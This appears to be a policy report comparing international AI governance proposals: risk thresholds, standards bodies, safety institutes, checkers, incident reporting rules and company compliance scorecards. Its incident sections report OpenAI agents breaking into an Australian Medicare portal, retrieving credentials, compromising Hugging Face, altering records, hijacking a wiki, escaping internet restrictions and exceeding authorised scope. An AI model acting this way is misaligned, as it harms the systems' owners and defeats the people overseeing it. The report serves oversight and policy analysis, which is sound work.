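A threshold combines a method of measurement, a limit, and a rule for doubtful results. The method is mainly a matter for engineers. The limit and the rule depend on how much risk people should have to accept, and the recommendations differ on who decides that.

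Under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the standards for its own model. It knows the model best, but it could publish a strict-sounding limit of 50% without saying what happens when a test result has an uncertainty interval of 31–83%.

**A national authority** would decide under the Paris Call, at least where it sets or recognises safety standards. It can hold all developers in its country to the same limit, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. But limits may differ between countries. If one government sets the limit at a 40% success rate and another at 60%, a developer in the more lenient country could publish the weights of a model that succeeds half the time, and people in the stricter country could download them the same day.

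An international body like the one the Call for Control envisages could close this gap by setting a common limit. But governments with very different interests would have to agree on a number, which ministers failed to do after the Seoul summit even without China in the talks.

Countries could use a common test for AI risks and set their own limits, much as they can use comparable breath tests for drink-driving while their parliaments set different alcohol limits. This would probably work well enough for most AI risks. For example, a bank in one country can accept a fraud detector that a neighbour's regulator would reject. It would work much less well for published model weights or an AI agent that escapes, because the harm doesn't stay in the country that accepted the risk. A common limit is worth the long negotiation mainly in those cases.

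### Standards bodies and safety institutes

Formal standards bodies offer legitimacy. At ISO, each participating country has one vote. A draft normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Drafters must also respond to objections. The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the few places where Chinese and American engineers negotiate the same text on AI. World trade rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a country that adopts an ISO method is harder to accuse of protecting its own companies.

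However, the process is slow, often taking about three years. If experts had begun writing a formal standard for testing agents in 2023, it would have been published at about the time agents broke into Hugging Face, and its methods would have been chosen before anyone had seen such an attack. Many of the experts who write standards also work for companies, so a consensus may reflect what the industry is already willing to do.

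Safety institutes offer speed and access. The first joint test took about two months, and the Network published its guidance seven months after members met in San Diego to discuss best practice. Some institutes have agreements with developers and can test models before release, which an ISO committee can't do. They can also use experts with security clearances, who are often the only people able to judge whether a model's weapons advice would work.

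That access belongs to individual institutes, not to the Network. The first two joint tests used publicly available models, so they don't show that members can work together on a secret one. The Network's guidance also lacks the authority of a formal vote among all countries, and an institute that writes the first draft has considerable influence. The guidance builds on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American member. NIST (2026) has announced that this member will continue to advocate "U.S. interests" in the Network. The US government can therefore shape how other countries measure AI, even though it rejects international control of the technology.

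Institutes could try out methods and revise them every few months, and ISO could adopt those that have stopped changing. School-style tests with automatic grading may be nearly ready for ISO to adopt, but agent tests are not.

### Who is missing

The complaint that poorer countries have little say applies to both. Poorer countries can join ISO, but many can't afford to send experts to years of meetings, and ISO charges for most of its standards. Civil society groups usually have to work through national delegations, where companies tend to have more staff. The report on AI governance by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, as describing a "huge hunger" to take part.

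Kenya's experience shows that members of the Network don't all have the same role in its joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of the three tests to trace what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya labelled and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second test and wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, for the third. There is no record that it ran a model in any of the three.

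Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either, so money can't be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. But four non-lead institutes had a substantial role in designing the agent tests, and Kenya's was the only one of them that did not also run models. Its staff could define a new kind of fraud to test for, but Singapore supplied the rules for scoring it.

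This affects accuracy as well as fairness. The automated judges in the agent tests disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry that relied on these judges could conclude that an agent is safer than it is. The people best placed to notice the problem had little control over the tools, though the records can't show that their lack of control caused the errors.

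Better hardware alone would not solve the problem. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study, but researchers in Barcelona designed it and ran it on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Only two of the projects gave their African teams a high degree of independence, and in both the team controlled the design as well as the resources. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, they sensibly recommend that each participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

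Civil society groups attended the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, so they are not entirely excluded. But the guidance appeared at about the same time, which left them little chance to influence it there.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether certification to management-system standards prevents harm by comparing serious incidents at certified companies and similar uncertified ones. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so the fairest comparison would follow the same companies before and after they were certified. If certification made no difference, governments would have little reason to accept it as proof of safety.

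For model evaluations, the Network could repeat its first exercise under stricter conditions. Several institutes would test the same model using the same written instructions, without conferring until all had submitted their results. In 2024, the teams' maths scores converged only after they had pooled their code. The method would be ready for a formal standards body if the institutes now agreed on which side of a threshold the model fell. Otherwise, an ISO standard would only give an unreliable test more authority. The institutes should use questions that the model has not seen in training. NIST began offering tests on secret datasets in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, although the first ones cover subjects such as genomics and public safety, not loss of control.

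The same exercise could test the complaint about representation. Kenya's institute would design and run the Kiswahili part with its own scoring rules, and Singapore would test the same models with the Network's usual tools. If Kenya found dangers that Singapore had missed, other members would have a practical reason to share control. If the results matched, the complaint would still be valid on grounds of fairness, but governments could trust their existing tests more.

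## Who checks developers and who is told about incidents

A government learns nothing from a test if only the developer runs it and sees the result. The recommendations therefore also cover who should check developers and whom developers should tell about incidents. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much the proposals would have helped. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, and in July a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

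### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | What the checker sees | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself, as in the Hiroshima reports | Everything, but outsiders see only what it publishes | The company | Whatever management decides, and perhaps bad press |
| An auditor the company hires, as in the White House accord | The controls and records that the contract covers | The company | A report to a board committee |
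| An evaluator with guaranteed access, as in the Call for Control | The model, and enough else to assess its risks | Not settled | Not settled |
| A national authority, as in the Paris Call | Whatever national law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Orders, fines or a ban, if the law provides for them |
| An international institution, as in the Call for Control | Whatever states agree to show it | Probably member states | A meeting of states |

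Auditors would depend less on the companies they check if a government collected a fee from every developer and chose the auditors itself. None of the texts in the table includes such a scheme.

The Call for Control recommends mandatory testing before deployment. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model that got into the Australian portal was experimental, ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products and was not intended for public release. An evaluator given access only shortly before a launch would never have seen it. To examine such models, evaluators would need access during training and internal use, the stages that the Paris Call's promise on shutdown covers.

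Even an evaluator inside the company could miss such an event. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Suppose a developer has records of a billion runs and 1,000 of them contain a break-in. An evaluator who reads 10,000 runs at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. She would need to search all the records with her own tools. The records would also need to be protected from the agents, since some agents altered such records at Hugging Face.

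A national authority has the strongest remedies, but its powers mostly apply only within its own borders. Australia can summon OpenAI's executives to a hearing, but it can't search the company's servers in California. An international institution could search them only if the United States agreed.

### Employees who know first

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Australian breach by 12 August, so some employees knew about it four weeks before the government did. The confidential channels that governments promised in the Paris Call are meant for such employees, but the promise covers concerns about "systemic risks". It is hard to tell whether a break-in at a statistics portal would qualify, so an employee who is unsure whether she is protected may well keep quiet.

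The Call may also fail to protect whistleblowers in countries that have not signed it. For example, Canada could take a report from an engineer in San Francisco, but it could not stop her employer from dismissing her. The United States was not among the Call's first signatories, so she would have to rely on American law.

OpenAI has since set up its own internal reporting process, which it announced on 16 September when it disclosed six more incidents, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Any employee can now flag a suspected case, but the company's safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. This is of little help when the company knows about an event and prefers not to publish it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and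 chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident, so an employee who disagreed would have needed someone outside the company to report it to.

### How one country could check another's developers

A government that distrusts a foreign developer needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. That evidence could come from hardware records, inspections and attested tests. These methods are at quite different stages of development.

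**Hardware records** show how much computing power a developer has used. Robert Trager, a professor at Oxford, has called for an international reporting regime that covers both developers and the companies that supply their computing power. He argues that it would help detect attempts to avoid national regulation (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024).

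If developers and data centres both report computing use, an official can compare their reports. Suppose a developer declares one training run that used 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, while its data centres report 45 million. The other 16.2 million might have gone to serving customers, or to a secret run on the same chips that lasted about 34 days. The official cannot tell which from the totals, but she knows to ask about the difference. This is ordinary bookkeeping, so governments could start soon if they agreed to, but it works only if the data centres report honestly.

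**Inspections** could check whether developers comply. Inspectors can already count chips and read electricity meters, but methods for confirming what the chips are computing without exposing trade secrets are still being researched.

**Attested tests** come with proof of which model took them. The process could work like this:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number.
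2. The test runs on secure hardware, which signs a statement containing the model's fingerprint, the test's fingerprint and the result.
3. A foreign official checks the signature, without needing to see the weights or the questions.
4. Later, the official asks for the fingerprint of the model on sale and confirms that it is the same one.

Cloud companies already offer hardware that can sign such statements for other purposes. The technology is less mature for frontier models, partly because they run across many chips at once, and a state that owns the chips and can take them apart may be able to defeat it. Even a perfect signature can't show whether the test was any good or whether the developer has a second model it never declared.

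These methods are mainly for catching a developer that hides a model or lies about a test. They would reveal little about an agent that misbehaves during a declared training run. Other countries depend on incident reports to learn about that kind of misbehavior.

### What the OECD counts as an incident

The OECD's experts and officials spent more than 18 months on a shared vocabulary, according to *Name it to tame it*. The OECD published the result in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024).

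An **AI incident** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD lists four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a self-driving car creates a hazard if it runs a red light at an empty junction and causes an incident if it hits a cyclist.

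An incident is serious if, for example, it kills someone or causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The OECD then designed a form for reporting AI incidents. It collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

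Perset and colleagues make the date, the country and the name of the system optional in an incident report. This makes sense for a patient who does not know which chatbot misled her, but it would also let a developer file a complete report without identifying its own model. They allow reporting systems to make more criteria compulsory, and a system for developers should do so.

The OECD framework defines what an incident report should contain but does not require anyone to file one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices that designers of a reporting system face, including who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens after a report is filed. The OECD leaves these three to governments. When Perset and colleagues wrote, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor included only events already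 reported in the news media. The OECD planned to let people submit reports directly.

A common reporting form would still help countries compare cases. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed that countries make their incident reports interoperable before the 2027 meeting, according to a United Nations transcript.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had set its agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. On 18 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then turned to the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server, opened non-public files and wrote a small file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

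OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach (or 83, if both dates are in Australian time). The company was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 before telling the government.

The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he spoke to reporters about it on 23 September. He said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

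The first report was also partly wrong. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys, but later said publicly that the agent had retrieved credentials, among other things. A good reporting rule would therefore require updates as well as an early warning.

#### Whether anyone had to report it

The Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown call all came after OpenAI's email, so it is fair to judge them by what they would have required had they existed in June.

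Under the OECD's definitions, the breach was at least a hazard, because similar access to another server could have exposed patients' records. It was less clearly an incident, because nobody's health suffered and no essential service stopped, though the cost of closing and repairing the portal might count as indirect harm to property.

The G7's Hiroshima code would probably cover the breach under its request to share information about incidents. But its request to watch for incidents applies to deployed models, and OpenAI could have replied that it had not deployed this model.

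Under the Call for Control, whether the breach should have been reported depends on whether it was "serious". Services Australia rated its impact as low, while Albanese spoke of "extreme concern". If an agency and its prime minister can differ this much, a company that would rather not report can easily find a reason not to. The leaders addressed their request to report to governments and regional organisations, so Australia might have had to warn other countries, but OpenAI would not have had to warn Australia. Albanese signed the text, which appeared two days after his office learned of the breach and two days before he discussed it publicly.

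The Paris Call fits the case better. Its signatories recognised the value of sharing "timely information" about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and about "precursor signals of serious harm". A break-in that did little damage could well be such a signal. Companies and governments are among those who should share the information, but neither promised to meet a deadline for doing so.

For the Bridgetown summit, Berliner Zeitung reports that the UN's proposed framework should include cross-border reporting of serious incidents. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions only sharing lessons from such incidents. Cross-border reporting would have warned Australia, whereas a lesson could arrive a year later, after a full investigation.

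The same OpenAI review found three other Australian cases that would be even harder to classify. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls and failed, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. At Victoria's health department, agents used an access key that someone had left exposed, and it is unclear whether the data behind it was supposed to be open. At a crime statistics office in New South Wales, an agent obtained internal logs and settings using credentials it got from a public mapping tool. Under a rule limited to serious incidents, OpenAI might have reported none of these. A rule that included hazards would cover at least the failed attempts, and a regulator who saw all four cases would notice a pattern that no single agency could see.

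### The breach of Hugging Face

The second case involves clearer harm. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and accessed limited private data. This harmed a company's property, so it meets the OECD's definition of an incident. About 1,200 agents also exchanged messages in ways their developer had not planned, which almost certainly counts as a control incident.

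Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A duty on developers to notify victims would not have helped much, because OpenAI could not report an attack it had not yet discovered. A shared register might have helped. If Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker and OpenAI had reported agents escaping from a test, someone who received both reports could have connected them.

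Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July. If May is right, there may have been warning signs weeks before the main attack, and reporting them would have been more useful than any later report.

OpenAI and Hugging Face have since signed the Paris Call. Its passage on incidents also covers sharing "between AI companies". The table compares how the texts would apply to the two cases.

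| Text | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Who should hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | A hazard, perhaps an incident | An incident | Left to each reporting system | None |
| Hiroshima code | Probably covered | Probably covered | Companies, governments and researchers | None |
| Call for Control | Only if serious | Probably covered | Governments | None |
| Paris Call | Probably covered | Covered | Governments and companies | "Timely" |
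| Bridgetown call | Only if serious | Probably covered | Other countries | None |
| EU code of practice | Only if a serious breach | Probably covered | The EU's AI Office | Five days |

### What a deadline would change

The last row is there for comparison, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is tied to a law. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. The time limit for a first report depends on the harm:

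- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

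If the portal had belonged to an EU government and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to file its first report by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Australia. But the time limit runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so the first 55 days would not have counted. A developer that never searched its records could stay within the deadline indefinitely, so the deadline needs to be paired with a duty to search them. Under the code, developers report to regulators, so the victim might still have to wait for a regulator to pass on the news. A lawyer could also argue that the AI Act does not cover an experimental model that nobody meant to release.

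OpenAI now accepts that it was too slow. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). But nine days later his colleague Chris Lehane said OpenAI contacts an affected organisation once it is confident it has identified something. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he committed to no timeline, although Singapore had asked AI companies to share details immediately.

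Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once. Both preferences are reasonable. Early warnings will include false alarms, and even Services Australia, which has a 24-hour security centre, needed five days to confirm a real warning. A country without an incident response team might be better off with fewer reports and help in acting on them. But it can't fix a vulnerability it doesn't know about, which is a reason to send technical support with the warning.

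### Confidential or public reports

Confidentiality can protect people while a flaw remains unfixed. If OpenAI had published its findings on 10 September, any attacker could have tried the same method on the portal until it went offline five days later. Companies may also report more freely when they do not expect press coverage, especially about near misses, which they could easily keep to themselves. Aviation collects many near-miss reports in confidence for this reason. Victims may want privacy too, and OpenAI lets the organisations it has affected decide whether to be named.

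One argument for publishing incident reports is that the developer and the victim may both prefer silence. While Services Australia was investigating the breach, its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about it without the other's consent. He may only have wanted time to check the facts, but the agency's systems had missed the break-in for almost three months, which gave it a reason to avoid attention.

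Outsiders also find incidents that companies have not disclosed. According to NDTV, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. A confidential report to one government also does not help the operator of a similar portal in another country.

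OpenAI's new process for publishing incidents aims for six business days when a case is ready and 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Cases that involve third parties can take longer. This is reasonable, because the third party may need to repair its systems, but the public could wait longest to hear about incidents that harmed somebody else.

Much of the disagreement disappears if developers tell different people about an incident at different times. The developer could tell the victim and a national authority immediately and in confidence, then publish once the flaw is fixed or a fixed period has passed, whichever comes first. Security researchers already do something like this with software flaws, often with a 90-day limit. Without a limit, a developer could delay publication indefinitely by saying it is still investigating.

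*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Developers should not be the only source of reports, since a wiki's former administrator, for instance, might notice strange edits long before an AI company reviews its logs.

### What would show which oversight works

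A developer could plant 20 staged break-ins in its records and give its own team, a hired auditor and an independent evaluator the same amount of time to find them. If the auditor found 18 and the evaluator 19, the evaluator's guaranteed access would add little. If the auditor found three because the contract covered only written policies, governments would know not to rely on such audits to catch rogue agents.

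Real incidents are harder to score because nobody knows how many there are, but two checkers who search the same records independently can estimate the total. Suppose the company finds 40 incidents and an evaluator finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The evaluator has found 60% of the company's incidents. If she has also found 60% of all incidents, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four remain undiscovered. If only six incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200, with 136 undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both checkers tend to find the same easy incidents.

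Regulators could also publish how long developers take to discover an incident and then to report it, and what share of incidents outsiders found first. The number of reports alone is a poor measure, because it should rise when a reporting system starts to work. It also matters whether companies fix the problems found. If hired auditors found as many problems as national authorities did, but companies fixed far fewer of the ones auditors found, the audits would lack enforcement.

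Two friendly countries could test international verification without waiting for the United States and China. Each would run several training jobs, declare all but one, and let the other's inspectors use hardware records and site visits to look for the undeclared one. If the inspectors couldn't find it in a country that wanted the trial to succeed, they would be unlikely to find one hidden by a rival.

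## Whether companies and governments do what was asked

Until governments run trials like these, outsiders must rely mostly on what developers publish to judge whether they keep their promises. Several teams have scored that material. Their results matter to the dispute over binding rules, because a voluntary text is useful only if companies follow it.

### Who published a safety framework

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. The UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave them until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Four companies joined the original 16, and according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and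 xAI.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). These include all three Chinese signatories. The other two companies did less than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

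Some of the 12 were late. xAI had only a draft until August 2025, six months after the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new signatories as late as 7 February 2025, so some of them may have had little time. Mistral and Z.ai had more time, having signed in May 2024, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral still signed the Paris Call five months later.

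A published framework may also leave out the Seoul promise to stop when safeguards fall short. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six signatories, fewer than a third of the total, included both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework contained neither.

### How reviewers scored the frameworks

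*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and a firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Hardly any had a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

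The median score of 18% measures companies against a benchmark that goes beyond what they promised in Seoul, so it is not the share of promises a typical company kept. For example, a company lost marks for not having an executive risk officer, though nobody in Seoul promised to appoint one. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark to show how far AI companies are from older dangerous industries. They calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

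Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company with good practices but a thin framework would score badly, and one that ignored an impressive framework would score well. xAI, for instance, had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the report that normally contains them. Grok 4's cyber abilities also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after the model. The draft was not binding, but xAI could not have removed the thresholds so easily if an outside regulator had set them.

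SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, so readers may want to discount that result. But the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can check whether they were too generous.

### Who filed a Hiroshima report

Thirteen companies pledged to take part when the OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese ones, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. The OECD published the first 19 reports that April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the first round eventually produced 25. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs was among those that filed.

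Of the nine leading developers in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had filed. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not eligible. Meta, Mistral and xAI were eligible but had not filed. Meta's absence is especially awkward because it sat on the task force that helped shape the questions.

The OECD reviewed the reports and found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Companies also told the OECD that preparing a report had benefited them internally, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites as evidence of the framework's value.

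None of this shows that the companies follow the Hiroshima code, because OECD staff did not verify the answers. The companies that filed reports might also have taken the same steps without the code. The Future of Life Institute classed the reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as substantive, but it was judging how much the companies disclosed.

OpenAI's practice has fallen well short of its good report. The code asks developers to share information about incidents. In the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, 15 days before the Medicare breach, which OpenAI was slow to report.

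### Two broader scorecards

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then grade the companies on the areas they know, deciding for themselves which indicators matter most. The institute averages their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

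| Company | Seoul framework | SaferAI score | Hiroshima report | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | 34% | Filed | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Published | 33% | Filed | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Published | 20% | Filed | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Published | 21% | Not filed | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Promised, not published | None | Not eligible | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Never promised | None | Not eligible | D- (0.87) |
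| xAI | Published | 16% | Not filed | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Never promised | None | Not eligible | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Promised, not published | None | Not filed | F (0.33) |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of its other results in the table. Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, did better than two signatories, xAI and Mistral.

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the average score of the eight companies in both fell from 1.56 to 1.39 points. Some of the fall may be due to changes in method, because the institute added a panel member and two indicators on harms and military use. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

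The institute relies on official statements that it cannot check, and it cannot assess how well companies guard their model weights. It also campaigns, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which is a policy the institute supports rather than a safety practice. Averages can also hide important changes. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although reviewers criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause.

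*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the academic study closest to a true compliance test, though it covers an earlier set of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and gave a point wherever a company's own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise.

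The average score was 54% (an online version of the abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 52%). OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero could mean that a company had no protection or that it kept its protection secret, and secrecy may be wise. The companies had promised to publish information on only one of the eight subjects, so the scores partly measure something they never agreed to do. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own and have little to steal. The study is good evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their promises on security, but much weaker evidence that companies break them.

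### The promise to hold back an unsafe model

A promise to hold back a model is a harder test of voluntary restraint than a promise to publish a framework, because a developer loses far more by withholding a model it has spent heavily to build.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments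 have built a lasting alternative.

A reasonable argument for Anthropic's condition is that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one could ever have to pause, and only while it was well ahead. The Seoul commitments make no exception for companies that are behind.

Companies can also revise such policies easily. METR's *Published company policies* shows four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more since February 2026.

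Yet within months of these retreats, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work:

- **7 August:** OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" capability level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.
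- **31 August:** Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- **Late September:** OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with tools, after an agent slipped past internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
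- **28 September:** Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These decisions are evidence for voluntary restraint. The companies presented them as their own choices, and some meant losing time in a race where weeks matter. The pause of 7 August also fits OpenAI's published framework, which, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. The shelved release is the most persuasive case, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before customers had the model.

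The other pauses are less persuasive. Several followed break-ins, so they show only that companies respond to accidents, as most companies do. Judging by the announcements, they were also partial or short. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it gave up only an upgrade. Customers might also have rejected an agent that ignores its limits.

No public record shows how often a company should have paused and didn't. These cases also did not clearly test the situation that Anthropic's new condition covers, in which a developer must stop while a rival overtakes it. The change of policy shows that a government cannot plan around such a promise, because a company can withdraw it just when keeping it would start to harm its business. It does not prove that Anthropic became reckless, given what it did in August.

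By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause.

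### Whether governments kept their own promises

Governments have generally delivered the reports, meetings and new bodies they promised, but they have done worse when they had to agree on limits.

| Promise | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support an international scientific report on AI risks | Bletchley, 2023 | Interim report in May 2024, first full report in January 2025 |
| Develop monitoring tools for the Hiroshima code | G7, 2023 | OECD reporting framework in February 2025 |
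| Link national testing institutes | Seoul, 2024 | Network since November 2024, with three joint tests |
| Propose shared thresholds for severe risks | Seoul, 2024 | None by the Paris summit, the planned date |
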